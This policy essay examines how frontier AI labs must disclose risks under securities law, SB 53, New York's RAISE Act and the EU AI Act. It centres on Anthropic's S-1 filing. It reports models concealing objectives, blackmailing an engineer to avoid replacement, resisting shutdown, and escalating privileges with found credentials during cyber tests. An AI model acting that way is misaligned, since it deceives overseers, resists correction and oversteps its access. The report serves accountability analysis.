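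A lab must file its important contracts as exhibits. Ordinary commercial contracts are exempt unless the business depends heavily on them, as an AI lab may depend on its contract with a single cloud provider. The lab can redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 it hasn't needed the SEC's permission to do so, but it must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full text. A lab could probably redact the price it pays per chip-hour, but not a commitment to spend $100 billion, because any investor would think that important.

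Lighter rules apply to an "emerging growth company", one with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. It can supply two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executives' pay. Anthropic's revenue is far above that limit, and it left the "emerging growth company" box on its filing's cover page empty. SSI, the lab the public knows least about, has no revenue and would qualify if it listed now.

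The SEC may soon require less disclosure from all listed companies. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on cutting Regulation S-K back to material information. The agency has also been working on letting listed companies report every six months instead of quarterly, and an AI lab can release a new generation of models between two such reports. Since September 2025, the SEC has no longer delayed a share sale on the grounds that the company requires shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration. Such a requirement would make a class action over a misleading prospectus much harder.

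### Who is liable for a misleading prospectus

Buyers who sue over a prospectus under Section 11 of the Securities Act have a much easier task than investors in a private round, who usually have to rely on the fraud rule.

| | Private round (Rule 10b-5(b)) | Public sale (Section 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about a material fact that the rules require | Not enough for a claim | Enough |
| What the lab knew | Buyer must prove knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant, since the lab is liable even for an honest mistake |
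| Reliance on the statement | Buyer normally has to prove it | Buyer usually does not |
| Cause of the loss | Buyer has to prove it | Defendant has to disprove it |
| Who may have to pay | Whoever made the statement | The lab, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters, and experts for the parts they certified |

The imaginary lab whose training method worked in only one run out of five could lawfully tell private investors nothing about its experiments. But its prospectus would almost certainly have to warn that the method its business depends on had not worked reliably. The lab could still keep the method secret. It could probably also omit the number of runs, as long as the warning did not suggest a success rate better than one in five.

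Damages are basically the price the buyer paid, up to the offer price, less what the share is worth when the buyer sues. Suppose Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50 because of something it had wrongly left out. If all 980 million shares qualified, buyers could claim $32.3 billion. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could still claim at most $33 a share. Every claimant also has to trace their shares to the registered sale, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), and this gets difficult once other shares are trading.

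A lab has very little defence once a buyer has shown a material error in its prospectus. Its directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can plead due diligence by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the prospectus was accurate. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys, the banks' due diligence defence failed because their lawyers accepted the managers' answers without properly checking them against the company's contracts and minutes.

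Banks can rely more on whatever an expert has certified, which usually means the audited accounts. No auditor certifies a lab's description of its safeguards, so banks have a heavier duty to check the claims they are least able to judge. That duty fell on the 22 banks that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted on Anthropic's sale, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. A careful bank would need to question the engineers and read the test reports, or hire somebody who can. The lab could name an outside testing firm as an expert in the prospectus, but the firm would then share the liability, and few would want that on an $81 billion deal. In a private round nobody has a comparable legal reason to check, and some of Theranos's investors didn't.

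Section 11 also encourages long lists of warnings, because leaving one out could cost a company billions, while an unnecessary one adds only a paragraph to the filing. Listed companies get some statutory protection for their forecasts if they attach proper warnings. This protection excludes initial public offerings, so a company going public has even more reason to be thorough.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

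Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI and listed in June, had 38 out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so a long risk section does not mean that a company thinks its product could cause a global catastrophe.

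ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built and ran them without proper safeguards. Anthropic said that both its own people and outside researchers and officials hold this concern. It added that its most capable models could already give meaningful help to someone developing chemical or biological weapons.

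The passages on misbehaving models are more specific. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It said its ability to measure whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, "may decline as a result" (extracts in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

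Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, but investors cannot check this themselves.

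Anthropic also relies on Claude to do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine this work or plant flaws in the training of its successors. Ortutay quotes its warning that AI might then progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic is disclosing a product risk to investors, and also admitting that its staff increasingly depend on its models to help check those models.

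The filing is vaguer about safety spending. Anthropic stated that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", which does not commit it to any particular sum. It also acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic doubted that any single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and thought the whole insurance industry might be unable to.

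### What investors learned, and what they could have read elsewhere

Most of the news in the filing was about money. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. An apparent loss of $80 billion came mainly from an accounting rule that counted it as a loss when notes that investors could exchange for shares rose in value along with the company.

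Anthropic had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate (Mills put it at $750 billion). Some of its contracts require it to make minimum payments regardless of demand, but its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. A few large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, provide much of its revenue.

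These figures are also useful to people who don't buy shares. Delaying a model for more safety tests is expensive for a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers, and before October outsiders could only guess at the cost.

The warnings about AI itself were mostly familiar. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was often "playing the hits" for a new audience. In some cases Anthropic had already given the public more detail than it now gave investors. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks published with the model in May 2025, described a test set in a fictional company. The model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. An investor who knows only that models have shown behaviour "resembling"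 blackmail can't tell whether this happened rarely or often. Anthropic had also already admitted that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to an ABC News headline.

The biggest difference concerns the odds of disaster. Nolan points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Shortly before the filing, one Anthropic employee resigned with a warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle this. They wrote that "concerns have been raised" and did not give any odds or names.

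Anthropic could probably leave out Amodei's estimate lawfully, because the estimate was already part of the total mix of information and nobody can verify it. But most investors would surely want to know if the head of a drug company thought its best-selling pill had a one in ten chance of killing everybody. Anthropic lists among its risk factors the possibility that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

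### Does the filing play the danger down?

Mowshowitz thinks it does. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

His most serious point concerns "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which he calls the core of the business plan. He reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. The same process is also listed among the risks, because it could outpace the company's ability to check its models. Investors must connect passages in different parts of a very long document to learn that the plan is also one of the gravest dangers.

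Mowshowitz is right about the wording of the central sentence. "Concerns have been raised" makes the concern sound like other people's, but Amodei holds it himself. The charge of playing down the danger is weaker for the passages on concealed objectives and the shrinking ability to measure alignment, because a company trying to look normal would include those only if its lawyers thought it had to.

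The risk section's length is also a problem. It takes more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, and it lists the possible end of humanity alongside key staff leaving and local opposition to data centres. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the list unusually exhaustive and said that public investors would find the technology's promise and dangers hard to gauge. The Supreme Court feared roughly this kind of overload when it set the test for materiality. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose sprawling lists of risks. That excuses Anthropic, but it also suggests that investors are used to skipping such lists.

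The best argument for the filing is that it admits past problems as well as warning of future ones. Companies often say that something "could" happen when it already has, which can be misleading. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and described the break-ins during tests as things that had happened. Mills called the result unusually candid. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this sort of openness is one of the great strengths of American markets.

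Critics also accused Anthropic of deliberately leaving out its results for July to September, when its growth slowed. Mowshowitz reasonably rejects this, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and no company that size could prepare proper accounts so fast. Bloomberg had in any case reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the quarter, and Mowshowitz expected the company to add the full results and the price in an amendment.

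### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft by June 2026. In late October Parekh wrote that OpenAI's listing was now expected in 2027, so the public may wait months to read the draft. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones. The delay gives OpenAI's lawyers time to study Anthropic's wording and how investors react to it. Readers can also compare the two filings. If OpenAI leaves out a danger that Anthropic described, such as models concealing their objectives, an analyst can ask whether OpenAI's models behave better or its lawyers were less forthcoming.

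Outsiders can write to the SEC while it reviews a confidential draft, but they must do so without seeing it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian non-profits and other groups that campaigns over OpenAI's charitable assets, has sent the agency a letter about the company. The SEC can press OpenAI to explain, for example, how its non-profit foundation controls the business. State attorneys general and the courts, rather than the SEC, decide whether OpenAI's reorganisation was fair to the charity.

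### Whether disclosure for investors serves the public

Two studies from 2026 help show whether Anthropic's filing is typical. Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' filings with 1,901 incidents from a set of 9,001 drawn from three public databases. They sorted the incidents and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk.

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in half of the 1,901 cases, usually both before and after the incident (845 cases). In 99 cases the company disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in seven it stopped disclosing it.

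The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because 1% of these harms matched an earlier disclosure, compared with about 29% when the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year.

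Once a company has a suitable risk-factor paragraph, it rarely changes it. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk factors to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported just 33. Anthropic's account of the stolen password is therefore very unusual. The public is missing more than these figures show, because 6,771 of the original incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. If it listed its shares, the disclosure rules would cover many more of these incidents, even if they required it to disclose only some of them.

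Saeri and colleagues looked beyond securities filings. They collected 539 documents, including annual reports, policies and ethics statements, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded each passage against the same list of 24 risks, and people checked every result. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points.

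Companies mostly acknowledged familiar problems, such as discrimination and fraud. The researchers found no relationship between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how often companies mentioned it. None of the largest 100 companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, or that developers might race each other at the expense of safety. Even among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, only two acknowledged misalignment, while 11 acknowledged discrimination.

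Anthropic had not yet listed its shares when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, but its disclosures would have stood out. It wrote at length about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and admitted that commercial pressure could conflict with safety. So investor disclosure can cover the most serious risks to the public, at least when a company thinks its own business is exposed to them. However, a company can easily acknowledge a risk without explaining its response. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported doing something about AI risks, but they seldom gave enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk a measure was meant to reduce.

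Defenders of the present rules argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and then has to appear in its filings. There is some evidence for this. In the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies missed 85% of harms such as discriminatory or abusive content before 2024 but only 3% since. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from new laws and how much from the attention that followed ChatGPT. They suggest that regulators could make more harms material by fining companies for them, though they would also support "double materiality", which requires companies to report serious effects on other people even if they never pay for them.

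Fines would not help with the risk of extinction. An investor who fears that AI will kill everyone has no financial reason to avoid Anthropic's shares, because government bonds would be worthless too. The investor can rationally ignore the warning and price the shares for the futures in which people survive. Even a frank prospectus therefore gives investors almost no reason to penalize the company for taking this risk. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

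Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", in which a lab would have to state who checks its AI's decisions and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti runs a register of 103 AI risks, and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in passing and the loss of human skills not at all. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but its disclosures in that role don't make up for these omissions, because they describe its efforts more than its results.

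Some of the register's examples are unfair to Anthropic. The company had nothing to do with the Dutch authorities' fraud algorithm, which wrongly flagged innocent people, and the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text did so for OpenAI. A prospectus describes one company, and no sensible reform would require it to cover the conduct of the whole industry. But the register's question about who can overrule the machine is a good one, and an investor in a company selling AI agents should want the answer as much as anyone.

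Compulsory reports can change what companies do. When Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so anyone can compare two companies or two years. Misalignment is harder to compare because it has no agreed unit. The closest substitute is the test results that labs publish with their models.

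## What labs must publish about safety

The main argument for making labs publish safety information starts from the fact that people can't opt out of a catastrophe the way an investor who dislikes the risks in Anthropic's prospectus can decline to buy shares. If a company exposes people to a serious danger, they have a fair claim to judge it for themselves, and they can't do so while the company holds all the evidence.

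The law professor Ann Lipton made a more general version of this argument in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020). Workers, customers and reporters have long learned about big companies from documents written for shareholders. They lose that source when companies can raise as much as they want in private. Lipton argued that lawmakers should decide openly what everybody else needs to know, instead of hoping that investors need the same information. SSI, for example, has to tell the public less about itself than a much smaller listed company does, even though investors valued it at $32 billion.

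In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. In their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies had no settled norms for transparency, and that outsiders knew too little about how labs acquire data, secure their models and test them before release. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to standards that policymakers set and other people check it. They did not endorse any particular bill.

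Publishing safety evidence is useful even though most people could not judge the danger from it themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. Few patients read drug trials, but they rely on doctors, journalists and rival researchers who do. Publication lets any of these people examine the evidence, including those the company would never have invited. The case for publishing is weaker for details that would help someone misuse a model. A lab can tell the public that its model gives real help with making a pathogen without publishing the model's answers.

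### Whether publication changes anything

A lab could announce that its new model might help someone kill thousands of people and still release it, so critics of disclosure laws say that publication without consequences changes nothing.

Restaurant hygiene grades used to be economists' favourite example of disclosure working by itself, but the evidence has not held up. In 1998 Los Angeles began making restaurants post a letter grade in the window, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Using better data, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions also fell afterwards in nearby counties that had changed nothing. Ho later became a senior adviser on the California report, which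 still recommended disclosure.

British companies cut their emissions once they had to publish them, so critics of mandatory disclosure are not right about every case. But restaurant hygiene grades may have achieved little, even though diners can quickly act on a single letter. A system card is much harder to use. If disclosure makes AI safer, it will probably do so through officials, courts and legislators.

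That is how California's law should work, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislators face a dilemma, because rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Published safety plans and test results give them evidence to write better rules with. New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws. This shows that disclosure laws spread, although it doesn't show that any lab has become safer. (One of the contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California report and now works at Anthropic.)

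A legislature can also make a lab's published safety plan enforceable. California fines a large lab that breaks its own plan or lies about following it. The critics' objection is much weaker against a law like that, as long as the plan's promises are clear enough to tell whether the lab has broken them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. At the speeds and prices assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100s, that much computing costs roughly $140 million. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

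Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the lab decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

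The statute lists the subjects a lab must address but sets almost no standards for them. For example, a lab must describe how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors, and it could arguably comply by writing that it seldom uses them.

The framework also has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of three things:

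- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed 10,000 people in 10,000 separate conversations. Even a large fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026.

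A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a lab releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. A developer below the revenue threshold must give a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to report any safety tests. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, as the biggest labs already did.

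Under the Act, a lab releases a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A lab can therefore use a powerful model internally for years without having to publish a transparency report on it.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the securities fraud rule, this one protects people who never buy shares, and it applies even if nobody relied on the statement or lost money. It exempts a statement only if the lab made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can break the rule.

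Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's reported revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity would hurt a company of that size far more than the fine.

The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A smaller lab that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but SB 53 contains no fine for doing so. The attorney general might be able to use California's general unfair competition law instead, although somebody would have to test this in court.

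### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording, including both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. The Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it also applies to Californian labs with New York customers.

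New York's law differs from California's in small ways that mostly make it stricter. Labs must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. A second violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules, including new publication requirements, without going back to the legislature. But New York left out California's whistleblower protections.

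New York also requires an ownership statement, which California does not. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file one before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years or whenever something material changes. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more.

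Anthropic, which listed in November, may therefore have nobody to name, while OpenAI would have to name Microsoft and its other big shareholders. Federal law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company identify themselves, but for a private lab the statement could be the first official record of who owns it. The office, however, only has to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute keeps developers' contact details off that list but leaves open whether the owners' names will appear. A developer that files nothing, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large lab.

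Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It goes further than they do by requiring independent auditors to review frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). In California, a lab that never hires an outside assessor only has to disclose that.

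Support for this approach is fairly broad. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. However, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

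### What Europeans can read

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it and adopt a copyright policy. According to the law firm Kennedys, they must also keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and explain the model to businesses that build on it.

Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ai-act-law.eu). That threshold dates from 2023 and is a tenth of the American one. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

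A company with such a model has to assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the company to publish any of the results. The commitment to publish comes from a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to providers of these most advanced models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance some other way.

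*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and of a report on each model. The model summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. But signatories have to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The lab makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and its business interests favour publishing less.

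The AI Office can ask for much more. Signatories must have ready a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards, and must keep these documents for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. The European approach therefore relies on the regulator to read documents the public can't see. California requires large labs to publish their frameworks online, so Europeans may learn more about a model from disclosures required by California than from those required by the EU.

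The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines can be far larger than the American penalties.

### Three imaginary labs

Suppose three labs operate in both California and New York after January 2027. The first has no revenue and has released nothing, but has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The second had $600 million in revenue last year and sells, in America and Europe, a model trained with the same number of operations. The third is a non-profit that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and put its weights online for anyone to download, including in the EU.

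| Duty | Silent lab | Seller | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York) | No | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each release (California, New York) | Not until it releases a model, and then without risk results | Yes, with risk results | No |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Yes, but neither Act sets a fine | Yes, with fines | No |
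| File an ownership statement (New York) | No | Yes | No |
| Publish a summary of training data (EU) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the EU's systemic-risk rules | No | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission accepts that the model is less risky |

Almost none of these duties apply to the silent lab, although its model took as much computing as the seller's. On the same assumptions about chips, the training run would have cost about $420 million, which a lab with SSI's reported funding could easily afford. The silent lab still can't lawfully mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and it must report certain serious incidents to the states in confidence. But Davis Polk points out that New York's Act doesn't let the authorities penalise a smaller developer for false statements about that risk.

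If the silent lab released its model, the public would learn which languages the model supports but would still have no right to see the safety results.

The non-profit's model took less than a seventh of the computing, so the non-profit has no obligations under either American law, but the model is well above the EU's threshold. Open-source developers don't normally have to produce the EU's technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that exception doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, even if they are free.

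The non-profit can try to avoid these duties by persuading the Commission that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. If it signs the code, it can also skip the published summary for a model at least as safe as one that already counts as a safe reference. Its model might well qualify, since far larger models are now on sale. Otherwise a fine of up to €15 million could force it to close. European law therefore requires the most paperwork for a model that anyone can download and test, while a model that nobody outside the lab has seen requires none.

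Any danger from the silent lab would come from its computing power, which a revenue threshold doesn't measure. There is still a reasonable case for the threshold. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue is easy to measure. They also recognised in the Act that smaller companies might become dangerous later and that the state might then need another law.

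California could fix this. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. A lab with billions in the bank surely qualifies, and a test based on money raised or annual spending on computing would cover it. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which labs the law covers. They can't at present, since nobody outside SSI and its partners knows whether SSI has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

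### When a shareholder's revenue counts

A lab with no sales could still be "large" because of its affiliates. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define an affiliate as a person or company that controls the lab, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Neither law defines control. American business law usually takes it to mean the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means.

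On that reading, a big minority shareholder's revenue normally would not count. Nvidia, for example, probably owns less than 16% of SSI. Unless it also has rights that let it run the company, its sales don't count, even though it takes in $500 million in well under a day. The revenue of a shareholder with 40% and the power to appoint most of the directors would count. The revenue of one with 20% and a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive might also count, though a court could easily go either way. The answer may depend on contracts that outsiders can't read.

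Common control could matter more for labs with very rich founders. If Jeff Bezos controls Project Prometheus, for example, the revenue of his rocket company, Blue Origin, would count towards Prometheus's total.

The laws don't define "gross revenues" either. Money from selling shares is not revenue, so SSI's roughly $8 billion of funding doesn't count, but interest on it might. At 4% a year, $8 billion would earn $320 million. A lab would need $12.5 billion to reach the threshold on interest alone, and some labs have raised more than that.

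### What labs publish in practice

Free Systems' collection has 28 cards from nine labs, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. SSI has none because it hasn't released a model. Long documents are common among labs with products to sell, but two assessments from December 2025 give some idea of what these labs leave out.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Its third edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Companies could submit their own answers, and the researchers gathered public information about those that didn't.

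The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from changes in the test, because the researchers added harder indicators and new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened once people used their models. The big American labs scored in the middle. The researchers suspected that these labs wanted to avoid an embarrassing score but had no reason to aim for a high one.

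Releasing weights did not guarantee a good score. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all let people download their models, and all scored poorly.

IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list. OpenAI might lose more by disclosing as much, because IBM's models are not at the frontier and rivals have less to gain from copying them.

The second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting measures from other companies' frameworks.

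The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, though a company could have scored 75% by copying the leaders. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

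The percentages measure whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a lab could be much safer or much less safe than its framework suggests. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for better risk management, and took their benchmark from an earlier paper that shares an author with this one. They accept that comparing a young industry with nuclear power will produce low scores, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could disagree with them.

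More worryingly, the study found that most companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A reader can't predict from this what a company will do, or show afterwards that it broke its word. SB 53 came into force only weeks after the study, so the scores don't measure the law's effects. But the law gives labs a reason to keep writing this way, because the state can fine a large lab for breaking its promises, and vague promises are almost impossible to break.

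Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, often without listing the changes or giving a reason. California now requires large developers to justify any material change. The company with the best score in the study made a very large change to its framework two months after the study came out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

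In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known safety framework at a leading lab. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up, regardless of what its competitors did. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that omitted this promise.

Anthropic published the new text with an explanation, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change in an interview with TIME. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and a list of safety goals that people could use to judge its progress.

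Because Anthropic published both versions of the policy, anyone could see that it had removed the promise to pause and judge whether its reason was good enough. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, the old promise was misleading, and removing it also gave people a more accurate picture of the company. Employees, customers and legislators who had counted on a pause could now plan without one.

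The people who would bear the risk could not make Anthropic keep its commitment, and they had no vote on the change and no right to advance notice. SB 53 would not have helped them much. It penalizes a lab for breaking its framework but lets the lab rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, which doesn't have to be convincing.

Anthropic's promise to pause training may not have been in the document that California enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and described its older policy as voluntary. If the promise appeared only in the older policy, the attorney general probably could not have fined Anthropic for continuing to train, or made it explain the change. Anyone relying on a lab's safety promise therefore has reason to check which document contains it.

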